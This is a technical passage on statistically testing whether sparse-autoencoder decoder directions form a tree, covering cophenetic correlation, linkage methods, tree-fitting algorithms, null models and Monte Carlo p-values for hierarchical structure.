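As with triples, quadruples chosen using an outside list of concepts are more informative than quadruples drawn at random. Two siblings and two features from other families test whether families are real. One feature from each of four different families, two under science and two under sport, tests for a level above the families. If science and sport are separate branches, $S$ should come from the split that keeps the two science features together, and the ratio should be near 0. If the families are flat clusters,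 the ratio should average 0.5, and each of the three splits should give the smallest sum about a third of the time. Counting how often the expected split gives the smallest sum is a useful second check, because the ratio is just as low when the data fit a different tree from the one on the list.

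## Fitting a dendrogram and scoring it with cophenetic correlation

The tests on triples and quadruples measure how far a set of distances is from being tree-like, but they don't produce a tree. Fitting a tree shows which features it groups together, and comparing its distances with the original ones shows how closely it fits. The most common method is to fit a dendrogram and score it with cophenetic correlation.

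### One table, three dendrograms

Suppose the features for cold, cool, warm and hot lie along a straight line at positions 0, 4, 13 and 23. These concepts aren't nested, so there is no hierarchy to find. Agglomerative clustering first merges the closest pair, cold and cool, at height 4. The three common linkages differ in how they measure distance from a group.

Single linkage defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their closest members. Warm is 9 from the group of cold and cool, so it joins them at height 9. Hot is 10 from warm, so it joins at height 10.

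Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs. Warm is now (13 + 9)/2 = 11 from the group, farther than the 10 between warm and hot, so warm and hot merge at 10. The two groups then join at 16, the mean of 13, 23, 9 and 19.

Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their farthest pair of members. Warm is 13 from the group but 10 from hot, so warm and hot again merge at 10, and the two groups join at 23. The table gives the height at which each pair first shares a group.

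| Pair | Original distance | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, cool | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| cool, warm | 9 | 9 | 16 | 23 |
| warm, hot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| cold, warm | 13 | 9 | 16 | 23 |
| cool, hot | 19 | 10 | 16 | 23 |
| cold, hot | 23 | 10 | 16 | 23 |

Single linkage gives a chain that adds one feature at a time, while the other two give a pair of pairs. PRIMER-e's *Single and complete linkage*, a page from the guide to a statistics package, shows a similar difference on real data by comparing trees built with four linkages from the same sampling sites. Only the single-linkage tree looks substantially different, with long chains and some sites left on their own.

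### Why the heights are always an ultrametric

Suppose that, of any three items, $x$ and $y$ merge first, at height $h_1$. The third item, $z$, then joins both of them at height $h_2$, so the three pairwise merge heights are $h_1, h_2, h_2$. If $h_2 \ge h_1$, the two largest are equal and the triple satisfies the ultrametric inequality. The argument doesn't use the original distances.

The heights must never fall from one merge to the next. Single, average and complete linkage meet this requirement, but centroid linkage, which measures the distance between the groups' centres, can break it. For example, if three points form an equilateral triangle with side 1, two of them merge at height 1 and the third joins at 0.87, which is its distance from the midpoint of the other two.

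Single-linkage heights form the subdominant ultrametric, as *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* (2026) explains. To see why no larger ultrametric fits below the original distances $d$, let $u$ be any ultrametric that lies below them, and take a chain of points $x = x_0, x_1, \dots, x_r = y$. Applying the ultrametric inequality along the chain gives

$$u(x,y) \;\le\; \max_i u(x_i,x_{i+1}) \;\le\; \max_i d(x_i,x_{i+1}).$$

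This holds for every chain, including the one whose longest step is shortest, and the length of that step is the single-linkage height.

Single linkage heights are never above the original distances, and complete linkage heights are never below them. If the two methods give the same heights, the original distances must equal those heights and are therefore an ultrametric. Conversely, *Gromov-Hausdorff stability of linkage-based hierarchical clustering methods* (2013) proves that single, complete and average linkage all return an ultrametric unchanged. An analyst can therefore run both single and complete linkage and compare their heights. For cold and hot, the heights differ by 13, and the original distance is 23.

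Researchers disagree about which linkage to prefer. Carlsson and Mémoli set out a few conditions that a hierarchical method should satisfy and proved that only single linkage satisfies them all. Single linkage is also stable, meaning that a small change to every distance causes only a small change in the heights. But the 2026 paper on the subdominant ultrametric points out that this guarantee doesn't address large changes to a few distances. The guarantee also doesn't cover adding one intermediate feature, which can do a lot of damage, as Murtagh's chaining effect shows. According to the Psychometric Society, researchers in psychology have generally treated complete linkage as the default since a 1967 paper by Johnson.

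### Computing the cophenetic correlation

The cophenetic distance $t_{ij}$ between two items is the height at which they first share a group. Gentleman notes in the R manual page *Cophenetic Distances for a Hierarchical Clustering* that these distances have "many ties and restrictions". A dendrogram of 4,096 features has about 8.4 million pairs of features, but their cophenetic distances can take at most 4,095 different values.

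The cophenetic correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the original distances and the cophenetic ones, taken over all pairs:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(t_{ij}-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2}}.$$

In the temperature example, the mean distance is 13 and the squared deviations from it sum to 242. The average-linkage heights also have a mean of 13, and their squared deviations sum to 126. The numerator, the sum of the products of matching distance and height deviations, is also 126. The correlation is 126/√(242 × 126) = 0.722. Single linkage scores 0.713 and complete linkage 0.712.

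The two 126s are equal for a reason. Under average linkage, each height is the mean of the original distances it replaces, which simplifies the formula to

$$c^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-t_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2}.$$

The denominator is the squared error of a star that places every pair at the mean distance. So $c^2$ is the share of the star's error that the dendrogram removes, which is 52% here. For a five-item table in the R manual, taken from a 1973 textbook by Sneath and Sokal, the star's squared error is 17.0 and the dendrogram's is 0.3, so the correlation is 0.991.

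The cophenetic correlation avoids one of the problems that affect $U$ and the average δ because it compares the dendrogram with a star. A star already fits random directions well, and that fit does not raise the correlation. Adding the same amount to every distance, or doubling all of them, also leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Why average linkage tends to score highest

In a tree of a given shape, all pairs that first meet at the same merge must share one height. Setting each height to the mean of those pairs' original distances minimises the squared error and gives the highest correlation that the shape allows. Average linkage uses this mean, whereas single linkage uses the smallest distance and complete linkage the largest. So when another method produces the same shape as average linkage, as complete linkage does in the temperature example, average linkage can't score lower.

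Bock's *Probabilistic Models in Cluster Analysis* (1996) describes a statistical model by Degens in which the right linkage method depends on the kind of error in the data. The model assumes that the observed distances are a true ultrametric plus independent random errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the heights of the most likely ultrametric are averages of the observed distances. If errors can only lengthen distances, and small errors are more likely than large ones, single linkage is the right method. If errors can only shorten distances, a modified form of complete linkage is right. Scoring by correlation amounts to assuming normally distributed errors.

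MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, suggests using the coefficient to compare clusterings from different algorithms. That comparison favours average linkage whether or not its tree is the right one. Ranking trees by their largest error on any pair can favour a different method. Cold and hot are 23 apart, but a path between them through the other features has no step longer than 10. An ultrametric can't put two features farther apart than the longest step on a path between them, so if every error is at most $e$, then $23 - e \le 10 + e$, and $e$ is at least 6.5. Adding 6.5 to every single-linkage height achieves this minimum and leaves the correlation at 0.713. The largest error is 7 for average linkage and 14 for complete linkage.

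Average linkage doesn't always give the highest cophenetic correlation, even among trees whose heights are average distances, because it merges greedily and never undoes a merge. If we keep the chain that single linkage found but replace its heights with averages (4, 11 and 17.3), the correlation rises to 0.775. Average linkage can't produce this chain because it merges warm with hot at the second step.

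A method can score well without producing a dendrogram. *A cophenetic correlation coefficient for Tocher's method* applied the coefficient to a technique that sorts items into groups without nesting them, and replaced merge heights with the average distances within and between groups. On garlic cultivars described by six traits, Tocher's method scored higher than two hierarchical methods, average linkage and Ward's method. Its average distances need not satisfy the ultrametric inequality, which gives it more freedom to match the data.

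### What a high correlation leaves open

The clustering algorithm sees the distances before it is scored on them, so even unstructured data gets a respectable score. The effect is easiest to calculate for three random directions. Their distances are approximately independent draws from a normal distribution, and average linkage merges the closest two and gives the other two distances their mean. The correlation is then the cosine of an angle that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60 degrees, so its average is

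$$\frac{3}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/3}\cos\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac{3\sqrt3}{2\pi} \approx 0.83.$$

The score can never be below 0.5, and 61% of unstructured triples score above 0.8.

Larger sets are harder to fit by chance because the number of distances grows much faster than the number of heights. With 100 random directions, a tree shape chosen without looking at the distances would have a correlation of only about 0.14, even with the best heights. Average linkage does better because it chooses the shape to fit the data. The size of the improvement depends on the number of items and how the vectors were generated, so no fixed threshold can suit every study.

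Software manuals show no consistent standard for a good cophenetic correlation. MathWorks says that a good solution should have a value very close to 1, but an example in its *cophenet* documentation describes a correlation of 0.63 on exam grades as a "reasonably good representation". R's example on crime statistics for American states has a correlation of 0.77, and the example in PRIMER-e's *Cophenetic correlation* has one of 0.958. These values are hard to interpret unless we know what correlation unstructured data of the same size would give.

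Flat clusters also raise the coefficient. Suppose two groups of 20 features have no internal structure, and distances between the groups exceed those within them by four times the standard deviation of the noise. Average linkage then scores at least 0.89, because the final merge alone accounts for 80% of the variance in the distances. The earlier example of 20 fully absorbed families of five, in 2,304 dimensions, would score about 0.98 without any grouping of the families, although its average $\delta_q$ was close to that of random directions.

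As with triples and quadruples, an analyst can look for deeper levels by repeating the test on one feature from each group. If the groups are flat, the correlation should fall to the value expected for the same number of random directions.

One unusual vector can have a similar effect. Suppose 99 hidden states are nearly equidistant, and an unusually long one is farther from them than they are from each other by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Only 2% of the pairs include the long vector, but the dendrogram attaches it last and scores at least 0.81. Repeating the calculation without the most distant items would expose the problem, as with the relative δ.

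A dendrogram's cophenetic correlation needs to be compared with the values that random data produce. Rohlf and Fisher proposed the coefficient as a test for nested clusters in a 1968 paper on random data sets. Bock recommends keeping only classifications that are more pronounced than those found in random data. He adds that analysts usually have to simulate the null distribution, because the relation between data and dendrogram is too complicated to derive it exactly. Greenacre's *A simple permutation test for clusteredness* uses random permutations to test whether any level of a dendrogram is more clustered than expected by chance, and to choose where to cut the tree.

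An analyst can also score a tree whose branching is fixed in advance, fitting only its heights to the distances. For features matched to WordNet nouns, the analyst can keep the WordNet tree, set each node's height to the mean distance between the pairs of features that first join there, and compute the same correlation. Shuffling the nouns among the leaves and recomputing gives a baseline score for an arbitrary assignment.

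An analyst could guard against noise from the choice of text by building a dendrogram from class means computed on half of the text and scoring it on means from the other half. This does not guard against fitting the accidental angles between unrelated directions, because those angles are the same in both halves, so a tree fitted to them would also fit the second half.

### When a perfect tree gets a poor score

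A dendrogram places all its leaves at the same depth, so it can misrepresent a perfect tree whose leaves lie at different depths. In the example tree with the longer physics edge, average linkage recovers the right groups, merging tennis with cricket at 4, biology with physics at 6, and the two pairs at 10. But the true distance to each sport is 8 from biology and 12 from physics, so the cophenetic correlation is 0.83, which is also the average for three random directions.

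The score can be higher when the tree is wrong. If the physics edge grows to 9, physics is 10 from biology, while biology is 8 from each sport. Average linkage then merges biology with tennis and cricket and leaves physics on its own. This dendrogram has a cophenetic correlation of 0.89, although the distances still fit the original tree exactly.

Neighbour joining, which Saitou and Nei published in 1987 for building evolutionary trees, solves this problem by correcting for long edges. Let $r_i$ be the sum of the distances from item $i$ to all the others. The method joins the pair with the lowest value of

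$$Q(i,j) = (n-2)\,d(i,j) - r_i - r_j.$$

An item on a long edge is far from everything, so its $r_i$ is large and offsets its large distances. With the physics edge at 9, $Q$ is −48 for the pairs biology–physics and tennis–cricket and −38 for every other pair, so the method finds the right groups. It then replaces the joined pair with a new node, calculates the lengths of the edges to it (1 for biology and 9 for physics, both exact), and repeats on the smaller table.

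Like agglomerative clustering, neighbour joining returns a tree for any input. On the square of crossed attributes, the four sides tie for the lowest $Q$, so the tree pairs the items by size or by colour depending on how the program breaks the tie. The tree's largest error is 0.21, the same as a star tree's.

### TreeRep and DeltaZero

TreeRep, the algorithm in Sonthalia and Gilbert's 2020 paper, starts from the fact that any three distances obeying the triangle inequality fit a tree exactly. It picks three items at random and joins them to a new central node, using Gromov products as edge lengths. It then assigns each remaining item to one of seven zones of this small tree by comparing the item's Gromov products, and repeats the process in each zone. For $n$ items it takes at most about $n^2$ steps.

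If δ is zero, TreeRep recovers the tree exactly. Otherwise, each placement adds an error of at most δ to the item's distances to two of the three starting items, but Sonthalia and Gilbert have no bound on how these errors accumulate over the whole tree. In their experiments, TreeRep's trees were competitive in quality with those from neighbour joining. They left out average linkage because it assumes the distances form an ultrametric.

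DeltaZero, from Houedry and colleagues, changes the distances before building a tree. Given the original table $D_X$, it searches for a table $D$ that minimises

$$\mu\,\lVert D_X - D\rVert_2^2 + \delta_D,$$

where $\delta_D$ is their smooth approximation of Gromov's δ, estimated on random batches of 32 items, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the new table must resemble the original. After each step the algorithm repairs any violations of the triangle inequality, and it never lets a distance exceed its original value. At the end it applies the construction from Gromov's theorem to turn the adjusted table into a tree.

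Houedry and colleagues compared these methods by their largest error on any pair. The table shows four of their seven data sets. Two are networks, with distances counted in links. The other two contain high-dimensional vectors compared by cosine distance, so they are more like feature directions. Zeisel is a set of mouse brain cells described by gene activity, and IBD comes from a study of microbial DNA. The star column is a simple reference that sets every pair's distance to the midpoint of the possible range.

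| Data | Items | Largest distance | Star (at most) | Neighbour joining | TreeRep | Gromov's tree | DeltaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-elegans network | 452 | 7 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 5.90 | 3.33 | 1.87 |
| CS PhD network | 1,025 | 28 | 13.50 | 16.81 | 21.01 | 13.28 | 10.31 |
| Zeisel | 3,005 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| IBD | 396 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.01 | 0.70 |

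DeltaZero has the lowest error of the four fitting methods in every row, though Houedry and colleagues chose its settings for each data set to minimise the error. TreeRep has a higher error than neighbour joining in every row. This doesn't contradict Sonthalia and Gilbert, who emphasised average distortion, because this table gives the error for the worst pair.

Neighbour joining and TreeRep rarely beat the star in these rows, and no method beats it on IBD. Much of this is due to the scale of the tree distances. DeltaZero's tree never lengthens a distance, so its errors are all underestimates. Adding a quarter of the largest error to every leaf's edge would lengthen each distance by half that error and halve the largest error, to 0.35 on IBD and 0.12 on Zeisel. DeltaZero would then beat the star on both.

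A large misfit can come from the algorithm as well as from the data. On the same IBD distances, TreeRep's error is more than twice DeltaZero's. Gromov's δ helps to tell the two causes apart, because no tree can have a largest error below δ/2. If a fitted tree's largest error is close to that bound, a better algorithm couldn't reduce it much. If the error is several times larger, the analyst should try another method before concluding that the data aren't tree-like.

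A small error should also be compared with the error of a star. If all decoder directions are between 1.36 and 1.46 apart, a star fits their distances with a maximum error of 0.05, so a fitted tree with a maximum error of 0.04 is barely better. For any fitting method, the ratio of the tree's error to the star's is more informative than the tree's error alone.

DeltaZero also shows why the dendrogram must be compared with the original distances. Houedry and colleagues generated random networks of 3, 5 or 7 communities with 50 members each, linking two members with probability 0.6 if they shared a community and 0.2 if they didn't. Every pair of communities was equally connected, so there was no hierarchy above the communities. Optimising the distances made it much easier for clustering to recover the communities, and the researchers describe the new dendrogram as having a better and more balanced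 hierarchical structure. But the levels above the communities can't reflect how the network was built. A cophenetic correlation computed on the optimised distances would partly measure how well the optimisation had worked.

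## Comparing the scores with data that has no hierarchy

Every score for triples, quadruples and dendrograms can look good on data without a hierarchy. Four sets of eight vectors, all of length √3, are simple enough to check by hand and show which scores distinguish a hierarchy from the arrangements that most resemble one.

### Four sets with known structure

The first set is a binary tree with three levels. Each vector is the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors: one for its main branch, one for its sub-branch and one of its own. The squared distance between two vectors is 2 if they share a sub-branch, 4 if they share only a main branch, and 6 if they share neither.

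The second set has four pairs that are not grouped any further, with a squared distance of 2 within a pair and 6 between pairs. In the third set, every squared distance is 6. The fourth set has three crossed attributes, such as size, colour and shape, with two values each. Every vector is the sum of the unit vectors for its three values, so the squared distance between two vectors is twice the number of attributes that differ, and the vectors lie at the corners of a cube. The cube has the same three squared distances as the binary tree, 2, 4 and 6, but the tree has 4, 8 and 16 pairs at those distances, while the cube has 12, 12 and 4.

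The table gives the scores on plain Euclidean distances. Eight vectors make 56 triples.

| Score | Binary tree | Flat pairs | Equidistant | Crossed attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples violating the ultrametric inequality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Isosceles triples with a short base | 56 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilateral triples | 0 | 32 | 56 | 8 |
| δ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.586 |
| 2δ / diameter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
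| Cophenetic correlation, average linkage | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0.53 |

The number of violations and δ distinguish the crossed attributes from the other three sets, which all get the same perfect score. The isosceles count separates the equidistant vectors from the tree and the pairs. The cophenetic correlation is undefined for the equidistant vectors because their distances have no variance, but with a little noise it would take an ordinary-looking value.

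Keeping only one vector from each pair distinguishes the tree from the flat pairs. In the tree, the four remaining vectors have squared distances of 4 and 6 between them, and all four triples are isosceles with a short base. In the flat pairs, the four remaining vectors are equidistant.

The cube still produces a tidy dendrogram. Average linkage can merge the corners into four pairs at height 1.41, the pairs into two groups of four at 1.71, and those groups at 1.97. This dendrogram has the same branching as the tree's, whose merges are at 1.41, 2.00 and 2.45, but it removes only 28% of the squared error that a star would leave. The result again depends on how ties are broken. If the first three merges leave two opposite corners unpaired, the correlation is 0.41 instead of 0.53.

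Drawing one vector from each of the cube's pairs can also mislead. One draw gives a square, whose triples all violate the ultrametric inequality. Another gives four corners that are all 2.00 apart, which look exactly like flat clusters, so an analyst should repeat the step with several draws.

A ring can have a higher cophenetic correlation than the cube. Eight vectors evenly spaced around a circle, merged into four neighbouring pairs and then into two halves, score 0.64, about the value that the MATLAB documentation calls reasonably good. Yet the ring's relative δ is 0.586, the highest possible for Euclidean distances.

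### Null models, from weakest to strongest

Real vectors are noisy, so an analyst can't expect exact values and has to compare their scores with those of similar data without a hierarchy. A null model generates such data. The more properties of the real data it reproduces, the fewer explanations besides hierarchy remain if the real data still scores better.

The weakest null model is a set of random directions, drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, with as many vectors and dimensions as the real set. If the real vectors score better than these, distance concentration alone can't explain the result. The analyst needs to use a score that concentration doesn't already push towards its best value, such as the cophenetic correlation or a score that divides by the spread of the distances. Even then, a single tight cluster among the real vectors can be enough to beat random directions.

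The second null model draws vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. This reproduces the directions along which the real vectors vary most, and therefore their effective number of dimensions. If the real vectors score as more tree-like than the Gaussian ones, they are clumped in a way that a smooth cloud of the same shape is not.

Estimating the covariance is difficult when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. For example, a Gaussian fitted to 100 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a covariance with an effective dimension of only about 96. Unit vectors drawn from it would have distances that vary by about 5%, compared with 1% for the original directions. The original directions would then look about five times closer to an ultrametric than their null data, even though they have no structure. Estimating the covariance from the whole dictionary,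 which may have tens of thousands of columns, avoids most of this error.

The covariance also captures part of any hierarchy. In the binary tree of eight vectors, the split between the two main branches accounts for 7/17, or 41%, of the variance around the mean. The null data would vary just as much in that direction but would fill in the gap between the branches. Data with a real hierarchy can therefore score no better than the null data, particularly if the top split is strong and the lower levels are weak.

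Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used both kinds of random direction inside dictionaries. For the second kind, they estimated the covariance of a model's activations on 100,000 tokens of web text. In their first baseline, they froze the decoder columns at these random values and trained the rest of the autoencoder on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the second, they froze the encoder instead. In the third, they let each decoder column move but kept its cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or more.

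These baselines came close to fully trained dictionaries on the usual measures. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionaries, on how well a language model could explain the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. The largest gap was in reconstruction, at 0.79 against 0.85. A frozen decoder has random columns, so its geometry does not depend on what its features mean. Sensible feature labels that form a taxonomy are therefore not evidence that the decoder directions form a tree.

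The third baseline is the dictionary's decoder columns before training. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that training loss levels off early, while the columns are still close to where they started. If this is true of a particular dictionary, the distances between its columns partly reflect their random initial values. An analyst who trains a dictionary can save the initial columns and score them alongside the final ones.

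The third null model consists of flat clusters with the same number, sizes and internal spread as the real groups. One way to make it is to take the families from an outside list, such as WordNet, and apply a different random rotation to each family. This keeps the distances within each family the same but removes any grouping of the families. If the real family centres vary mostly along a few directions, random rotation will make the distances between families too uniform. In that case, drawing new centres from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real centres and keeping each feature's offset from its centre works better.

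A score that beats this null model is evidence for a level above the families, but it should be computed with one feature per family, because flat families alone can bring the cophenetic correlation close to 1 when all the features are included. They can also produce a high share of isosceles triples, as Murtagh's two flat clusters did.

The fourth null model uses crossed attributes and rings, because their dendrograms can have several levels. To generate crossed data, an analyst can invent a few attributes, assign a random direction to each value of each attribute, give each feature one value per attribute, and add up the directions for its values. A strong attribute crossed with a weak one looks like a tree that splits on the strong one first, so the analyst should try several ratios of strengths, chosen to keep the spread of distances close to that of the real features. Even if the real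 features score as more tree-like than one crossed arrangement, they could still have a different one.

There is also a direct check for crossing. If size and colour are crossed, the step from small red to large red is the same vector as the step from small blue to large blue. In a tree with perpendicular refinements, the step from biology to physics has nothing in common with the step from tennis to cricket. For four vectors $a, b, c, d$, squared distances are enough to compute the inner product of the two steps:

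$$(b-a)\cdot(d-c) = \tfrac12\big[d^2(a,d) + d^2(b,c) - d^2(a,c) - d^2(b,d)\big].$$

On a face of the cube this gives ½(4 + 4 − 2 − 2) = 2. Both steps have length √2, so the cosine is 1. For two pairs of siblings in the binary tree, all four squared distances are equal, so the cosine is 0.

### Dictionaries trained on untrained networks

The most demanding null model uses an untrained network. An analyst trains the same kind of dictionary on that network's activations, then matches features to concepts and scores them in the same way. If the dictionary from the trained network scores better, neither the text nor the dictionary's training method can fully explain its tree structure.

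*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of this control on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced every weight with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. A third used the model's weights from before training. The last replaced the embedding with fresh random noise each time a token occurred, so the same token had no consistent vector.

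In many settings, dictionaries from the randomised networks had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from the trained networks. The noise control scored near chance on interpretability. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, even in later layers, whereas features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

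The choice between these versions affects what a tree test can show. A null network that keeps the trained embeddings may inherit a hierarchy from them, since word statistics alone can arrange word vectors from coarse to fine. If the trained network's features are more tree-like than this version's, that suggests the later layers contribute something. If they are more tree-like than those of a network with random embeddings, that shows only that training contributed somewhere. The version with noise of matching size is a closer match than the weights from before training, because trained weights can have very different magnitudes from initial ones. Heap and colleagues also found that the matched-noise version behaved more like the trained model.

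*SAEBench* found a clearer difference between trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained network's dictionaries did much better on most measures that use known concepts, but the random network's dictionaries did better on one, targeted probe perturbation. A simple classifier on the activations reached 94% accuracy with the trained network and 84% with the random one. Much of the information about the input text therefore passes through an untrained network, and some of it could look like a hierarchy.

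These experiments show that the control is worth running, but not how tree-like an untrained network's decoder directions would be, because they compared only reconstruction, firing and labels. It also takes more computing time than the other controls, because each null data set requires training a new dictionary. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

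### From scores to a p-value

The Monte Carlo procedure is the same for every null model. The analyst chooses a score before looking at the results, computes it on the real data, then generates $B$ null data sets and computes the same score on each. If $k$ of the null data sets score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

If the real data came from the null model, they would be equally likely to rank in any of the $B+1$ places. Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real data set among those ranked and prevents a p-value of exactly zero.

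For example, a cophenetic correlation of 0.98 is unremarkable for a dendrogram of three features. For three random directions, this correlation is the cosine of an angle spread evenly between 0 and 60 degrees. It reaches 0.98 whenever the angle is below 11.5 degrees, which happens 19% of the time. With 999 simulated triples, $k$ would be about 191 and $p$ about 0.19. If only 3 of the 999 had reached 0.98, $p$ would be 0.004.

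With $B$ null dictionaries, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+B)$. Three null dictionaries cannot give a p-value below 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. At 12 hours each, 19 dictionaries take nine and a half days on one processor, and 999 take about 500 days. For the untrained-network control, it is therefore often more sensible to report the individual null scores next to the real one than to report a p-value.

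The null data must go through every step that the real data went through, including clustering. *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion* (2024) reports that, on data without clusters, an ordinary t-test between the two halves of a dendrogram gave p-values from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-40}$, because the clustering had already sorted the points by their values. When the 5% threshold was instead set using 5,000 null samples of 150 points, clustered in the same way, the false positive rate was 4.8%. For features, the steps to repeat also include removing near-duplicates, choosing one feature per family, and any choice between distances or linkages.

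Shuffling the entries of the distance table gives a poor baseline because it destroys the correlation between distances that share a point. Bock raises a similar objection to random graph models with independent links, since two items that are both similar to a third tend to be similar to each other.

An analyst who claims a hierarchy only when the features score as significantly more tree-like than every null model doesn't need to correct for the number of null models, because each added comparison makes a false claim less likely. But a correction is needed if the analyst tries several scores and reports the best one. The analyst should also report the size of the difference, because with thousands of features even a negligible difference can have a tiny p-value.

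### Uncertainty from the choice of features

A p-value against a null model does not measure how much the score would change with a different selection of features. The triples or quadruples are not independent observations, because they reuse the same features. A set of only 100 features has 3.9 million quadruples.

Suppose one feature in ten is so oddly placed that every quadruple containing it fails the four-point condition, and all other quadruples pass. In a random sample of 100 features, about 66% of quadruples would then pass. Treating the quadruples as independent would give this figure a standard error of 0.0002. But another sample might contain 7 odd features, or 13, which would change the share of quadruples that pass. The true standard error is about 0.09, more than 300 times larger.

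The analyst should therefore resample features, or whole families when the features in a family resemble each other. The usual bootstrap, which draws with replacement, causes a problem here. In a resample of 100 features, about 6% of quadruples would contain the same feature twice, and every such quadruple satisfies the four-point condition exactly. Leaving out one family at a time avoids these duplicates. If $s_{(g)}$ is the score without family $g$, and $\bar s$ is the mean of these scores over all $G$ families, the standard error is

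$$\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(s_{(g)}-\bar s\big)^2}.$$

This works for averages such as the mean $\delta_q$. It is unreliable for the worst-case δ, which may depend on a single quadruple and, if so, changes only when the analyst removes one of its four features. For δ, naming the features in the worst quadruple and examining why they violate the four-point condition is more informative.

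### Checking that the test can find a tree

If a score doesn't beat a null model, that is only weak evidence against a hierarchy when the test would also miss a real one. The analyst can check this by generating artificial vectors with a known tree structure, adding more and more noise, and recording the noise level at which the test stops detecting the tree.

We place the binary tree of eight vectors in 2,304 dimensions, add an independent random vector to each leaf, and draw one vector from each of the four pairs. These four vectors can be split into two pairs in three ways. If the test detects the two main branches, the split that pairs vectors from the same main branch should have the smallest sum of distances. The table gives a normal approximation for how often this happens. Noise is the squared length of the random vector divided by the squared length of the original vector.

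| Noise | Cosine, same sub-branch | Cosine, same main branch | Correct split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | over 99% |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 90% |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 55% |
| 99 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 40% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. With 30 times as much noise as signal, the hierarchy still exists, but a single quadruple is rarely enough to detect it. Averaging over many families would make weaker trees detectable. The analyst can run the full test on many planted sets, find the noise level at which it succeeds 80% of the time, and report the corresponding cosine. A negative result then means that any hierarchy is probably weaker than the planted one at that noise level.

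The noise should be added to the vectors, because adding it to the distances, as Degens's model does, may produce distances that no set of vectors could have.

Planting a tree directly among decoder directions tests only the last step, and dictionary learning may fail to recover the tree before that. In one experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and the features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

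Their features were random directions with no hierarchy, but a planted tree would lose features in the same way. Specific concepts are usually rarer than general ones, so the tree's lower levels would disappear first. A full check therefore requires planting a tree in the activations, training the dictionary on them, and then applying the selection and scoring steps. One dictionary design may recover a planted tree that another loses. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

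### Testing each merge in a dendrogram

A good overall score can come from one strong split near the top of the tree, with only noise below it. *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) traces one remedy to Felsenstein, who proposed attaching a p-value to each branch of an evolutionary tree.

*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) tests the merges one at a time from the top. At each merge, the null hypothesis is that all the points below it come from a single Gaussian distribution. The procedure fits a Gaussian to those points, draws many data sets from it, clusters each one the same way, and compares the strength of their top splits with that of the split in the real data. One measure of strength is the height of the merge. Another is the sum of squared distances to the two group means, divided by the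 sum of squared distances to the overall mean, which is low when the two groups are tight and far apart.

In their example, a merge joined groups of 43 and 53 points. Based on 1,000 simulated data sets, the p-value was 0.020 using the height and 0 using the second measure. Kimes and colleagues also fit a normal curve to the simulated values, which gives a nonzero p-value even when no simulated value is as extreme as the real one. Adding one to both counts in the formula above would give 0.001 instead of 0.

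The method has to estimate the null covariance from few points in many dimensions, so it assumes that a few directions have large variance and the rest share one small background variance. This leaves only a few variances to estimate. The mean and the directions don't matter, because shifting or rotating the data doesn't change Euclidean distances.

Testing many merges creates many chances for a false positive. At a merge with $N_j$ of the $N$ points below it, the method therefore uses the stricter threshold

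$$\alpha_j = \alpha\,\frac{N_j - 1}{N - 1},$$

and tests a merge only if the merge above it was significant. With 100 features and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the threshold for a branch of 10 is 0.0045. The simple Monte Carlo formula needs at least 220 null data sets before its p-value can be that low. *U-statistical inference for hierarchical clustering* (2018) uses the same thresholds with a different test, working down from the full set.

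In gene expression data from 300 tumours of three types, the top two merges were significant, but the three merges within individual types were not. In 337 breast cancer samples, the method found three groups. The next split had a p-value of 0.029, which is below the usual 5% threshold but above the corrected threshold of 0.018. Strict correction can thus miss real lower levels, and *Nested partitions* gives the same warning about correcting for tests on many branches.

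The procedure protects well against false positives, but it can be too conservative. When Kimes and colleagues sampled 50 or 100 points from a round Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the average p-value was 1.00, whereas an exact test would average 0.5. A non-significant result from a small set of decoder directions is therefore weak evidence that the set has no groups.

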